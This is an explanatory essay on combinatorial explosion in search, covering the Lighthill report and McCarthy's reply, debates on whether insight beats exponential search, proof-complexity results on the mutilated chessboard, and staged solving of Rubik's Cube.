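# Combinatorial explosion and the limits of search: can insight make vast search spaces small?

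## Search spaces, exponential growth and the question of insight

Combinatorial explosion is the very fast growth in the number of possible answers to a problem as the problem gets larger. A simple example is the Latin square, an n-by-n grid filled with n symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. There are 12 such squares with three symbols, 161,280 with five, and about 10^37 with ten. A ten-symbol square has only 100 cells, but no computer could list all the squares of that size.

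In many planning and discovery problems, the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially or faster with their size, whether that is the number of steps in a proof, stops on a delivery route or atoms in a molecule. Yet people do find proofs, routes and molecules. Since the early years of artificial intelligence, researchers have argued over whether this shows that a clever enough solver can avoid the growth, or only that it can delay the point at which it has to start trying candidates.

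### How the numbers grow

The search space of a problem is the set of all candidate answers, or of all sequences of steps, that a solver could consider. Its rough size depends on the branching factor, b, which is the number of options at each step, and the depth, d, which is the number of steps. There are b possibilities after one step, b × b after two, and b^d after d steps. Counting the shorter sequences as well gives (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). The shorter sequences add little, because the last level is larger than all the others combined. With b = 10, it holds nine tenths of the total. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) uses this formula in its account of the periods when AI research lost funding and confidence. For chess, with about 35 moves available in a position and about 80 moves in a game, the paper gives a figure of 10^123.

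A lock with twenty dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has b = 10 and d = 20, so there are 10^20 settings. A machine that tries a billion settings a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

Now suppose the thief has a heuristic, a fallible rule or estimate for choosing which options to try first or ignore. If it rules out half the digits on every dial, 5^20 settings remain, about 10^14, and the machine finishes in a little over a day.

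Suppose instead that the twenty dials are divided among four doors in a row, five to a door, and that each door opens as soon as its own five dials are right. Each door takes at most 10^5 tries. The tries now add instead of multiplying, so all four doors take at most 4 × 10^5 tries, or less than a thousandth of a second.

| Method | Settings to try | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
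| Half the digits ruled out on each dial | 5^20, about 10^14 | about 26 hours |
| Four separate doors of five dials | 4 × 10^5 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Both together | 4 × 5^5 = 12,500 | about 13 microseconds |

Pruning reduces the base of the power, while dividing the search reduces the exponent, which drives the explosive growth. To shrink the search as much as the four doors do, a heuristic that only prunes would have to cut the ten digits on each dial to fewer than two.

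This division helps only if someone notices that there are four doors and the doors are separate. Each door has to give its own signal when its five dials are right, and the setting that opens the first must not prevent the second from opening. If the doors give no sign until all twenty dials are right, the count is 10^20 again. If ten settings open each of the first three doors but only one combination of those settings leads through the fourth, the thief may have to go back and try again many times. The total then rises to about 10^8, which is still far smaller than 10^20.

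A related method is abstraction, which treats many detailed states or steps as one so that the solver can first find a coarse plan. If a plan needs twenty steps with ten options each, a planner who knows ten useful five-step routines can look for a plan made of four routines. There are only 10^4 such plans, but the right one may not be among them.

Faster computers help little when a search space grows exponentially. A computer ten times as fast can search the combinations of only one more ten-position dial in the same time. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd uses the speed of light, Planck's constant, the gravitational constant and the age of the universe to calculate that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations, on 10^90 bits, since it began. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives a rough total of 10^30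 operations for all the computers people had built by 2007. Even if testing a candidate took only one operation, testing every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices would take about 10^30 operations. Testing every combination of 399 such choices, or every possible order of a list of 81 errands, would exhaust Lloyd's limit for the universe. The total for man-made computers is long out of date, but each tenfold increase adds only three or four yes-or-no choices.

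These ceilings apply to a solver that tries every possibility. Two bodies of theory bear on whether a solver has to do that.

### What theory rules out

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the problem's size, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. At n = 100, n^3 is a million, while the exponential function 2^n is about 10^30.

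NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. The lock is an example, because anyone can quickly test a setting. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved or disproved the converse, P = NP, and most specialists expect it to be false. If it were true, a computer could quickly find whatever it can quickly check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A computer can translate any NP problem into any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

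PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP. Many two-player games, when generalized to boards of any size, are among its hardest problems. A winning strategy must include a response to every move the opponent could make at every turn, and no one knows a general way to give a short proof that a strategy wins.

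If a problem is NP-complete and P is not equal to NP, then no algorithm solves every instance of it exactly in polynomial time. This result concerns the hardest instances, as their size grows without limit. Most of the instances people meet may still be easy, or a nearly correct answer may be easy to compute. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem of Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of labelled examples. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable weights, because they need a good fit to the data they have, while the theorem concerns a perfect fit to any data at all. According to Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, the theorem does not make every practical case of training hard, but it removes any general reason to expect that a solution which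 exists can also be found.

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 looks more sweeping. They proved that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, meaning every way of assigning scores to the candidates. Suppose there are three boxes, each either full or empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it is full in four of the eight. Whatever the searcher finds there, the next box is full in half of the remaining arrangements. No order of opening the boxes is better on average than any other, and a rule such as "after a full box, try its neighbour" helps in some arrangements exactly as much as it hurts in others.

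The theorem is weak as an argument against intelligence because it averages over every assignment of scores with equal weight, and almost all assignments have no pattern. A patternless scoring of the 10^20 lock settings has no description much shorter than a list of 10^20 scores. The problems people actually pose can be described on a page. They come from physical laws or human rules, and similar candidates often get similar scores. The theorem implies that a heuristic works only where it fits some structure in the problem, but it doesn't determine how much structure there is or how hard it is to find.

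### Lighthill's charge and McCarthy's reply

The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), which he prepared in two months, found that in twenty-five years no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised. He singled out one general cause, their failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows explosively with the size of the store, so a program's success with coloured blocks on a table-top gives little reason to expect success in a larger world.

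Lighthill's clearest case was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to run the general proof procedures of mathematical logic on computers. According to Lighthill, the people most involved now admitted that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that worked were narrow. He praised DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, and attributed its success to the very detailed chemical knowledge its makers had built in.

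The sharpest part of Lighthill's argument is that such knowledge comes from people. He took "heuristic" to mean that a program stores and uses a large amount of human experience with the type of problem it is solving. For example, he wrote that a program searching for a path through a network needs stored human estimates of how close each point is to the goal. If only heuristic methods work, then the machine depends on human intelligence, which he called a serious setback to the more extreme versions of the AI philosophy. British academics and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

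John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, replied to Lighthill the following year. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy (1974) wrote that researchers had known about the explosion since the field's first years, and that by "heuristic" they ordinarily meant some way of keeping it in check. He admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was how to represent a problem. The terms in which a problem is stated determine its search space. Nobody yet knew how to represent ordinary knowledge of the world in a program, and most researchers thought they had to make progress on this before programs could acquire such knowledge for themselves.

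McCarthy also held that the methods of solving a problem depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. Any solver must pick out the relevant information from everything it has met before, and must be able to split a problem into "weakly connected subproblems" that it can think about separately, as in the ideal case of the four doors.

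McCarthy seems plainly right on the history. The two men were closer on the substance than their tone suggests, since both thought that general search fails without knowledge of the problem and becomes feasible with it. Lighthill's charge survives in one respect. When a program wins by using an estimate that took people decades to acquire, those decades should count as part of the work of solving the problem. McCarthy had no program to show that could do that work itself, and his reply on representation more or less concedes this.

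### Trial or insight

A more general form of Lighthill's argument is now common in debates about how powerful an artificial mind could become. On this view, high-level planning and neural networks that guess the promising branches only delay the explosion, and eventually any intelligence can only try candidates and keep what works, as evolution does. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes a related argument that the world is so unpredictable that, past some point, a planner needs exponentially more resources to evaluate the growing number of possibilities, so extra intelligence helps little. He answers that such limits may well be real and still be far beyond human ability.

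The usual objection is based on engineering. The parts of an engine or a computer processor can be combined in more ways than anyone could count. People designed working engines and processors after trying a tiny fraction of those combinations, whereas evolution produced neither in billions of years.

That is decent evidence, though weaker than it looks. Engineers did build prototypes, and many of those failed. We also see only the devices whose search spaces had usable structure, not the ones that nobody managed to design. So the example shows that insight can make some enormous spaces manageable, but not that it will work on the next one.

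Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "sooner or later". If a good theory cuts a million experiments to ten, the designer still proceeds by trial, but that matters much less. It matters somewhat more if each experiment takes a year, or if the plan allows only one attempt.

Research on human experts complicates both camps' positions. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that novices typically compare all the options carefully, while experienced people recognise a situation and see at once what to do. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. The floor collapsed just after they left; the fire was in a basement that he did not know existed. He had not searched through explanations, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Trained judgement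 like his is a learned estimate of which options are good, and it stores the results of earlier search or data. He needed almost no search that day because he had seen many fires before.

Such judgement also depends on feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Forecasters face the same task daily and soon learn whether they were right. When feedback comes late or never, long experience improves judgement little. Experts therefore do rely on trial and error, but they do it earlier, in practice that each of them can draw on for thousands of later decisions.

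In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, which was partly about whether progress comes from a few deep ideas or many small ones. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a few deep ideas were enough, Engelbart's group should have pulled far ahead of everyone. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the group much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and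 users.

Nine days later, Yudkowsky (2008) gave the opposite emphasis in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He described an insight as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", with calculus as his chief example. He contrasted insight with evolution in a parable about creatures that need to add. They first evolve the ability to add 5, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and go on collecting special cases until general addition would no longer give them an advantage. A person who understands addition can handle all the cases. He argued that humans can do this because they work in search spaces that compress, or at least on the part they know how to compress. Under the same condition, the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* gives a similar reading of his wider position, in which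 deep knowledge helps mostly by ruling out hypotheses that cannot work, so that the search can concentrate on the rest.

Yudkowsky granted that insights cannot be repeated on demand. For example, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. He thought Engelbart's group failed mainly because its tools did little to improve its ability to make tools, while Hanson blamed a shortage of small improvements.

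Both men argued from striking historical examples, and neither had a way to quantify the evidence. Yudkowsky himself remarked that discoveries are too unlike one another to measure on a common scale. The lock example shows why the historical record is hard to interpret. Splitting the dials among four doors shrinks the space from 10^20 to 4 × 10^5 in one step, but 165 successive improvements, each cutting the options on every dial by one per cent, shrink it by about the same amount. Someone who sees only the size of the space before and after cannot tell whether one great idea or 165 modest ones reduced it, and would have to examine how the work was done.

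For that purpose, a narrower definition than Yudkowsky's is more useful. An insight here is a new representation, lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one) or subgoal that makes the remaining search small, and the work of finding it counts toward the total. Noticing that the code of the twenty-dial lock is a ten-digit number written twice would be a modest insight, since it cuts the possible settings from 10^20 to 10^10. If the thief had to open a thousand similar locks by brute force to notice the pattern, that work counts too, although he can spread it over every such lock he meets afterwards.

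Anyone who claims that thought has beaten an exponential space in a particular case therefore owes an answer to four questions:

- How large was the space, in the terms in which people first stated the problem?
- What shrank it: a heuristic, a division into subgoals, an abstraction, a new representation, or trained judgement?
- What did the shortcut cost to find, in human work, computation or data, and for how many other problems does it serve?
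- How much search or testing remained afterwards?

The last answer depends heavily on the evaluator, the method used to judge how good a candidate is. A program can check a finished puzzle or a formal proof very quickly, so a solver can make millions of wrong guesses and keep searching. When the evaluator is a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, even a few thousand candidates may be too many to search.

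## The mutilated chessboard: a long proof that one idea makes short

The mutilated chessboard is a puzzle in which one observation replaces an enormous search. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover them exactly? The philosopher Max Black published the puzzle in 1946.

The board has 108 positions where a domino could lie. Each can be filled or empty, which gives 2^108 combinations, about 3 × 10^32. A more orderly solver always covers the first empty square, reading row by row. That domino can only go right or down, so the branching factor b is at most 2 and the depth d is 31. This gives at most about two billion sequences, which a computer can check. On a 20-by-20 board, though, the same method could produce up to 2^199 sequences, about 8 × 10^59.

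The colours of the squares show, without any search, that dominoes cannot cover the cut board. Every domino covers one black square and one white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same argument applies to every larger board with an even side.

The colouring argument has a narrow range. If any one black square and any one white square are removed, dominoes can always cover the rest. With more squares missing, counting colours can fail to detect an impossible board. For example, removing the two neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the other colour elsewhere leaves 30 of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner.

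The usual form of the puzzle also reveals part of the answer, because the squares of a chessboard are already coloured.

### McCarthy's challenge and the resolution rule

John McCarthy, who treated representation as the central difficulty in his reply to Lighthill, had already made the puzzle a challenge for machines in a 1964 memo, *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*. He restated it in formal logic, without mentioning colour, and asked for a program that could prove the covering impossible.

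Resolution soon became the leading method of automatic proof. It works on clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". Its only rule is to derive "P or Q" from "P or x" and "not x or Q". This is valid because P must hold if x is false, and Q must hold if x is true. To prove a set of clauses contradictory, a program applies the rule until it derives the empty clause, which contains no statements and so cannot be true. Logicians call such a proof a refutation.

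A T-shaped piece of four squares gives a small example. Covering it would take two dominoes, and there are only three places to put one, each joining the centre square to one arm. Let a, b and c stand for "there is a domino here" at those places. Every arm needs a domino, so three of the clauses are "a", "b" and "c". The centre has room for only one domino, so another clause is "not a or not b". Resolving "a" with "not a or not b" gives "not b". Resolving "not b" with "b" gives the empty clause, which completes the refutation.

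Resolution can refute every contradictory set of clauses, but the refutation may be very long, as it must be for the mutilated chessboard. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that the number of steps grows at least exponentially with the side of the board, and Michael Alekhnovich published another exponential lower bound in 2004. These bounds apply to every possible resolution refutation, so no search method limited to resolution can find a short one.

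Intuitively, the resolution proof is long because each clause lists individual dominoes, while "as many black squares as white" is a fact about all of them at once. The puzzle itself isn't computationally hard, since a standard matching algorithm decides in polynomial time whether dominoes can cover any given region. The exponential growth comes from the terms resolution has to use in its proof, which is close to what McCarthy had suspected about representation.

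### Adding new variables, symmetry and lemmas

In 1966, Grigori Tseitin described extended resolution. Bryant and Heule (2023) explain in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* that this method lets a proof introduce a new variable, which later steps can use in place of a whole formula built from earlier variables. For some problems, this reduces the shortest proof from exponential to polynomial size.

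*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) uses new variables to encode the colouring argument in a proof as a counter. If the missing corners are white, and each white square scores +1 and each black square −1, the first column totals −1. A vertical domino scores zero, so the squares whose dominoes stick out into the second column must total −1. Those dominoes cover squares of the opposite colours in the second column, which total +1. The whole second column totals zero, so the squares whose dominoes stick out into the third column total −1 again. This continues across the board to the last column, where the incoming dominoes cover squares that total +1. The last column must then total +1, but it lacks a white corner and totals −1, which is a contradiction.

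The counter only has to track the remainder after division by three. Division by two would not work, because +1 and −1 would leave the same remainder and the contradiction would vanish. Up to 2^n patterns of dominoes could cross the line between two columns of an n-by-n board, and the counter sorts them into three classes. This is abstraction, because the proof no longer has to distinguish individual patterns.

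Symmetry offers a different way to shorten a proof. Mathematicians often write "without loss of generality" when they consider one of several equivalent cases and skip the rest. *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (Buss and Thapen, 2021) studies rules that do this formally. These rules let a proof add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, provided that if any solution exists, some solution also satisfies the new clause. On the chessboard, for instance, a solver can always turn two upright dominoes that fill a two-by-two block so that they lie flat. A proof can therefore ignore every covering that contains such a pair.

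The third device is a lemma that a program proves once and applies many times. Bryant and colleagues divide the board into strips about √n columns wide, prove that the counter is unchanged across a strip, and then apply the result to each strip. In another version, they also divide the strips into tiles.

| Method | What it adds to resolution | Result on n-by-n boards |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose solver (Kissat) | Little or nothing | Over 65 million clauses at n = 20 |
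| Symmetry rules | Steps taken "without loss of generality" | Published proofs up to n = 50 |
| Decision diagrams, a compact way to store logical functions | New variables | Published proofs up to n = 128 |
| Counter modulo 3 | New variables that people designed | One million clauses at n = 140 |
| Counter with strips | Lemmas as well | One million clauses at n = 318 |
| Counter with tiles | Further lemmas | One million clauses at n = 384 |

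From about n = 380, the tiled proof is smaller than the formula that states the problem. But the standard checking program became impractical above n = 320 for the proofs without lemmas and n = 420 for the others, where it took more than 30,000 seconds.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the counter, which people supplied. The lemmas then shorten the proofs that use this idea. At n = 1,000, the tiled proofs are about nine times smaller than the proofs that use the counter alone.

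### Pigeons, holes and the value of a lemma

The mutilated chessboard problem is related to the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. On the cut board, each of the 32 squares of one colour needs its own partner among the 30 squares of the other, and can pair only with a neighbour. There are 10^11 ways to assign eleven pigeons to ten holes, but counting shows that every assignment puts at least two pigeons in one hole, so there is no need to check them individually.

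Resolution cannot count efficiently for the pigeonhole principle either. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the principle must grow exponentially. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that extended resolution needs only a polynomial number of steps. His new variables describe the arrangement that results from removing the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the last pigeon's old hole. Any arrangement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes, with no two sharing a hole, would then yield such an arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction.

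*Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) gives similar bounds for pairing problems on networks with few connections, so the chessboard is not an isolated case. Whether a richer set of rules helps depends on whether the added rules fit the structure of the problem. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution* (2026) studies a stronger system, whose clauses can include equations about whether a sum is odd or even. Refutations still grow exponentially there for a version of the principle that numbers the holes in binary. But Buss and Thapen get short proofs of the same version from symmetry rules, without new variables.

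Lemmas can also reduce the search itself. Bryant and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that asks for a colouring of an n-by-n board in n colours, so that no two squares a queen's move apart share a colour. They added a pigeonhole-style lemma that every row, column and long diagonal must use every colour. At n = 9, the time to prove the colouring impossible fell from 801 seconds to 0.26. At n = 10, a solver that had not finished within an hour without the lemma finished in 12.5 seconds with it.

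Logicians have worked out exactly how much lemmas can save in general. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen devised a proof system with a rule for using lemmas, called the cut, which lets you conclude B from a proof of A and a proof that A implies B. He showed how to remove every cut from any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". This result, called cut elimination, means that lemmas are never strictly necessary.

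Cuts can be necessary in practice. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with cuts, but whose shortest cut-free proofs grow like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height increases with each theorem. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. In logic without "all" and "some", which is enough to state the chessboard clauses, removing the cuts makes a proof at most exponentially longer.

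Cut-free proofs do narrow what a program has to consider when it searches for a proof, because every formula in them is a piece of the theorem or an instance of such a piece. A lemma can be any statement, so in terms of b^d, lemmas make d much smaller but leave b unlimited unless something suggests which ones to try.

### How people find the colouring argument

In *In Search of Insight*, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990) studied what leads people to the solution of the mutilated chessboard. They gave each volunteer one of four boards: a blank one, one with the usual alternating colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" in alternate squares, or one with "bread" and "butter". The puzzle is the same on all four, but the boards differ in how noticeable they make parity, which here means that the squares alternate between two kinds. People are so used to a coloured board that they may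 ignore the colours, whereas "bread" and "butter" are unexpected there and plainly form a pair.

The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle in about half the time the blank-board group took and needed fewer hints from the experimenters.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is a search among representations instead of moves. Most solvers begin by placing dominoes and make progress only when they look for another way to describe the board. They have many to choose from, including descriptions based on edges, rows, shapes or symmetries. Kaplan and Simon found that this second search was narrowed by cues on the board, prior knowledge, hints and a heuristic they called noticing invariants, which means looking for whatever stays the same across failed attempts. For example, whenever a solver places 30 dominoes on the cut board, the two squares left over have the same colour.

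So the failed placements supplied the data for the better representation. An objection like Lighthill's also applies to the experiment. The bread-and-butter board made the second search easier, but only someone who already knew that alternation mattered would have labelled the squares that way.

An older tradition, begun by the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, treats insight as a sudden restructuring of how the solver sees the problem. In *Insight Problem Solving*, Batchelder and Alexander (2012) explain that the first representation that comes to mind typically cannot lead to a solution. Once the solver finds one that can, the answer follows quickly, with a feeling of "aha!". They thought psychologists knew very little about the processes behind this. They classed the mutilated board as one of only two among their eighteen brainteasers that are strictly "move problems",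 with a clear starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves. The board therefore suggests a well-defined search space, but it is the wrong one for solving the problem.

*What makes an insight problem?* treats Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception to the general failure of search-based theories to explain insight. Later models tend to combine search with restructuring. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a test of 168 people on a different puzzle. Hints about where to search and hints about how to see the problem afresh each had little effect on solution rates when given alone. This fits the view that solvers need both, but the evidence is indirect.

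The suddenness of an insight is poor evidence that no search took place. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, argue that two ordinary processes explain why a break often helps. The solver forgets failed approaches, and chance events bring useful memories closer to mind. They also suggest that people can forget having worked on a problem. They quote a scientist, J. E. Teeple, who had "revelations" while reading detective stories on trains. Once he checked and found that he had been looking at the same page for about three quarters of an hour.

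Merim Bilalić and colleagues reported in 2019 that chess experts did better on the mutilated chessboard problem but had a weaker "aha!" experience. The experts were already used to thinking about the colours of squares, so they had done some of the work before they saw the problem.

### Why a short proof can be hard to find

Unless P = NP, short resolution proofs can be hard to find even when they exist, so a clever solver can't always skip the long search by looking for a short proof. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved this hardness result in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*.

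Atserias and Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a resolution refutation of every contradictory formula in time polynomial in the formula's size plus the length of its shortest refutation. Such an algorithm could still take exponential time on the chessboard, where every resolution refutation is exponentially long, and would have to be fast only when a short refutation exists. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have refutations of polynomial length from formulas whose refutations, if they have any, are all longer than roughly 2^√r, where r is the size of the formula.

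The proof converts any formula F into another formula, G, which states that F has a refutation of a certain length. If F has a solution, G is false, and the solution provides a quick way to refute it. The refutation of G goes through the supposed refutation of F line by line, using the solution to find something true in each line, until it reaches the last line, which is empty and so contains nothing true. If F has no solution, refuting G means proving that F has no refutation of that length, and such proofs tend to be hard. Atserias and Müller could not prove that the most natural version of G is hard to refute, so they built a harder version for which they could. A fast method for finding short refutations would therefore solve an NP-complete problem, deciding which formulas have solutions.

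Finding short proofs may also be hard in stronger systems. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) extends the hardness result to a system whose lines can include small groups of statements joined by "and". The short chessboard proofs use extended resolution, which is equivalent in power to Extended Frege. Atserias and Müller cite a result by Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák that no efficient method finds near-shortest proofs in Extended Frege if RSA encryption is secure. The security of RSA is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) concludes that one natural way of extending the resolution argument to strong systems is highly unlikely to work.

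On standard assumptions, these theorems rule out a general method that quickly finds a short proof whenever one exists. But they concern the worst case, so programs can still succeed on many of the formulas people care about, as modern solvers often do, and a person can still solve the chessboard problem by noticing the colours.

Practice in 2021 was in line with that. According to Buss and Thapen, nobody had a broadly useful heuristic for choosing which new variables to introduce. They thought systems without new variables might be easier to search, and one program had found short pigeonhole proofs in such a system without human help. It was much faster than ordinary solvers, but its search time still appeared to grow exponentially.

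## Rubik's Cube and other planning puzzles: dividing a problem into stages

The colouring argument solves the mutilated chessboard problem in one step, but most puzzles have no such trick. Solvers usually make progress by dividing the work into stages. Rubik's Cube is a good case for measuring the benefits and drawbacks of this approach because mathematicians know the exact size of its search space.

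The Cube is a planning task. Such a task consists of a starting state, a goal, and actions that change one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. On the Cube, the states are the arrangements of the coloured pieces, the actions are turns of the six faces, and the goal is a single colour on each face. There are about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. A machine that examined a billion of them a second would take nearly 1,400 years to finish.

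Most planning programs describe a state as a list of facts that are either true or false, such as "the parcel is in the van". Each action requires certain facts before it can happen and then changes certain facts. This format comes from STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time.

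The shortest plan may pass through exponentially many states, so a program may not have room to store it. The program can still find out whether a plan exists. It picks a state as a possible halfway point and checks whether half the steps can lead from the start to that state and the other half from there to the goal. It checks each half the same way, trying every possible halfway point if necessary. A plan of 2^100 steps is reduced to single steps after 100 halvings, so the program needs to remember only about 100 states at a time, although it would take far too long to run.

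Bylander also showed that planning can simulate any computation that uses limited memory, with each action representing one step of the computation. Planning can still do this when each action changes only one fact, so simple actions do not make planning easy. A planner needs other structure in the task, and the Rubik's Cube has a lot of it.

### Four stages for Rubik's Cube

The mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite divided the solution into four stages in *Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm*. After each stage, the solver permanently stops using some kinds of turn. The table lists his stages with worst-case lengths and descriptions from cuberoot.me, a site about the mathematics of the Cube.

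| Stage | Turns allowed | What the stage puts right | Cases | Most turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Which way round the 12 edge pieces sit | 2,048 | 7 |
| 2 | Only half turns of top and bottom | The twist of the 8 corners, and which edge pieces are in one middle layer | 1,082,565 | 10 |
| 3 | Quarter turns of left and right only, half turns elsewhere | Pieces move into places from which half turns can finish | 29,400 | 13 |
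| 4 | Only half turns | Everything else | 663,552 | 15 |

Multiplying the numbers of cases in the four stages gives the total number of arrangements, 4.3 × 10^19, but adding them gives 1,777,565. A computer can store a good sequence of turns for every case and then solve any scramble by looking up one sequence for each stage.

In the first stage, each of the 12 edge pieces is either the right way round or flipped, and the number of flipped pieces is always even. The first 11 pieces therefore determine the last, which leaves 2^11 = 2,048 cases. In the second stage, the corners can be twisted in 3^7 = 2,187 ways, and there are 495 ways to choose which four of the 12 edge places hold the middle-layer pieces. Multiplying these gives 1,082,565 cases.

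The sizes of the searches in each stage add instead of multiplying because no later stage can undo an earlier one. Once the solver stops making quarter turns of the top and bottom, no remaining turn can flip an edge piece. The other stages have similar invariants. The Cube can therefore be solved as four separate problems, although a cube that has passed the first stage looks as scrambled as before to an untrained eye.

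Thistlethwaite used group theory, the mathematics of operations that one can combine and undo, to find the stages. All sequences of turns on the Cube form a group, and the sequences that use only some of the turns form a smaller group inside it, called a subgroup. He needed a chain of subgroups in which each step from one to the next had few enough cases to list in a table. Finding one took mathematical work, but anyone can now use the same chain on every scramble.

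Dividing the problem into stages also makes solutions longer. Thistlethwaite guaranteed a solution by hand in 52 turns, and conjectured that a computer would need at most 45. Morley Davidson, John Dethridge, Herbert Kociemba and Tomas Rokicki proved in 2010 that 20 turns are always enough. The staged method takes more because the quickest way through the first stage may end at a position that is far from the solution.

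Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution. According to the blog post *Can a Rubik's Cube be brute-forced?*, searching for the shortest can take hours, while Thistlethwaite's method finds a solution almost instantly. Proving that every position can be solved within a certain number of turns is harder still. *Twenty-Five Moves Suffice for Rubik's Cube* (Rokicki, 2008) describes a program that solved over 16 million positions a second in 20 turns or fewer. At that speed, going through every position would take about 86,000 years, so Rokicki needed further ideas to prove a limit of 25.

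Kociemba found a useful compromise by merging the four stages into two. The first then has about 2.2 × 10^9 cases and the second about 2 × 10^10, according to cuberoot.me. These are too many for a program to look up, so it has to search within each stage, using tables to decide which branches to skip. In return, the solutions are much shorter than with four stages. The link collection *Rubik's Cube Solutions plus Puzzles and 8-Balls* gives an average of 19 turns for Kociemba's program. It also lists DeepCubeA, which uses a trained neural network instead of subgroups and finds a shortest solution 60 per cent of the time.

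### Macro-operators and interfering subgoals

People who learn the Cube as a hobby rarely use Thistlethwaite's stages. They put pieces in place a few at a time, usually layer by layer. But every turn of a face moves eight pieces, so any turn that helps an unfinished layer is likely to damage a finished one.

In 1985, the computer scientist Richard Korf studied how macro-operators can help solve a puzzle in stages without losing earlier progress. A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of actions that a planner treats as a single action. On the Cube, a good macro disturbs the finished pieces and then restores them, so its only lasting effect is on the pieces that still need work.

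Suppose a solver places one piece at a time, corners first. The first corner piece can be in eight places with three possible twists, which makes 24 cases. The second corner has 21 cases, the third 18, and so on. The edge pieces then have 24 cases, 22, 20, and so on. Multiplying these numbers again gives 4.3 × 10^19, but adding them gives only 257, and one macro for each case is enough to solve any scramble. The solver may need up to 18 macros in a row, and many are long, so the solutions take far more turns than Thistlethwaite's. Someone must also find the macros, by search or by mathematics, but only once.

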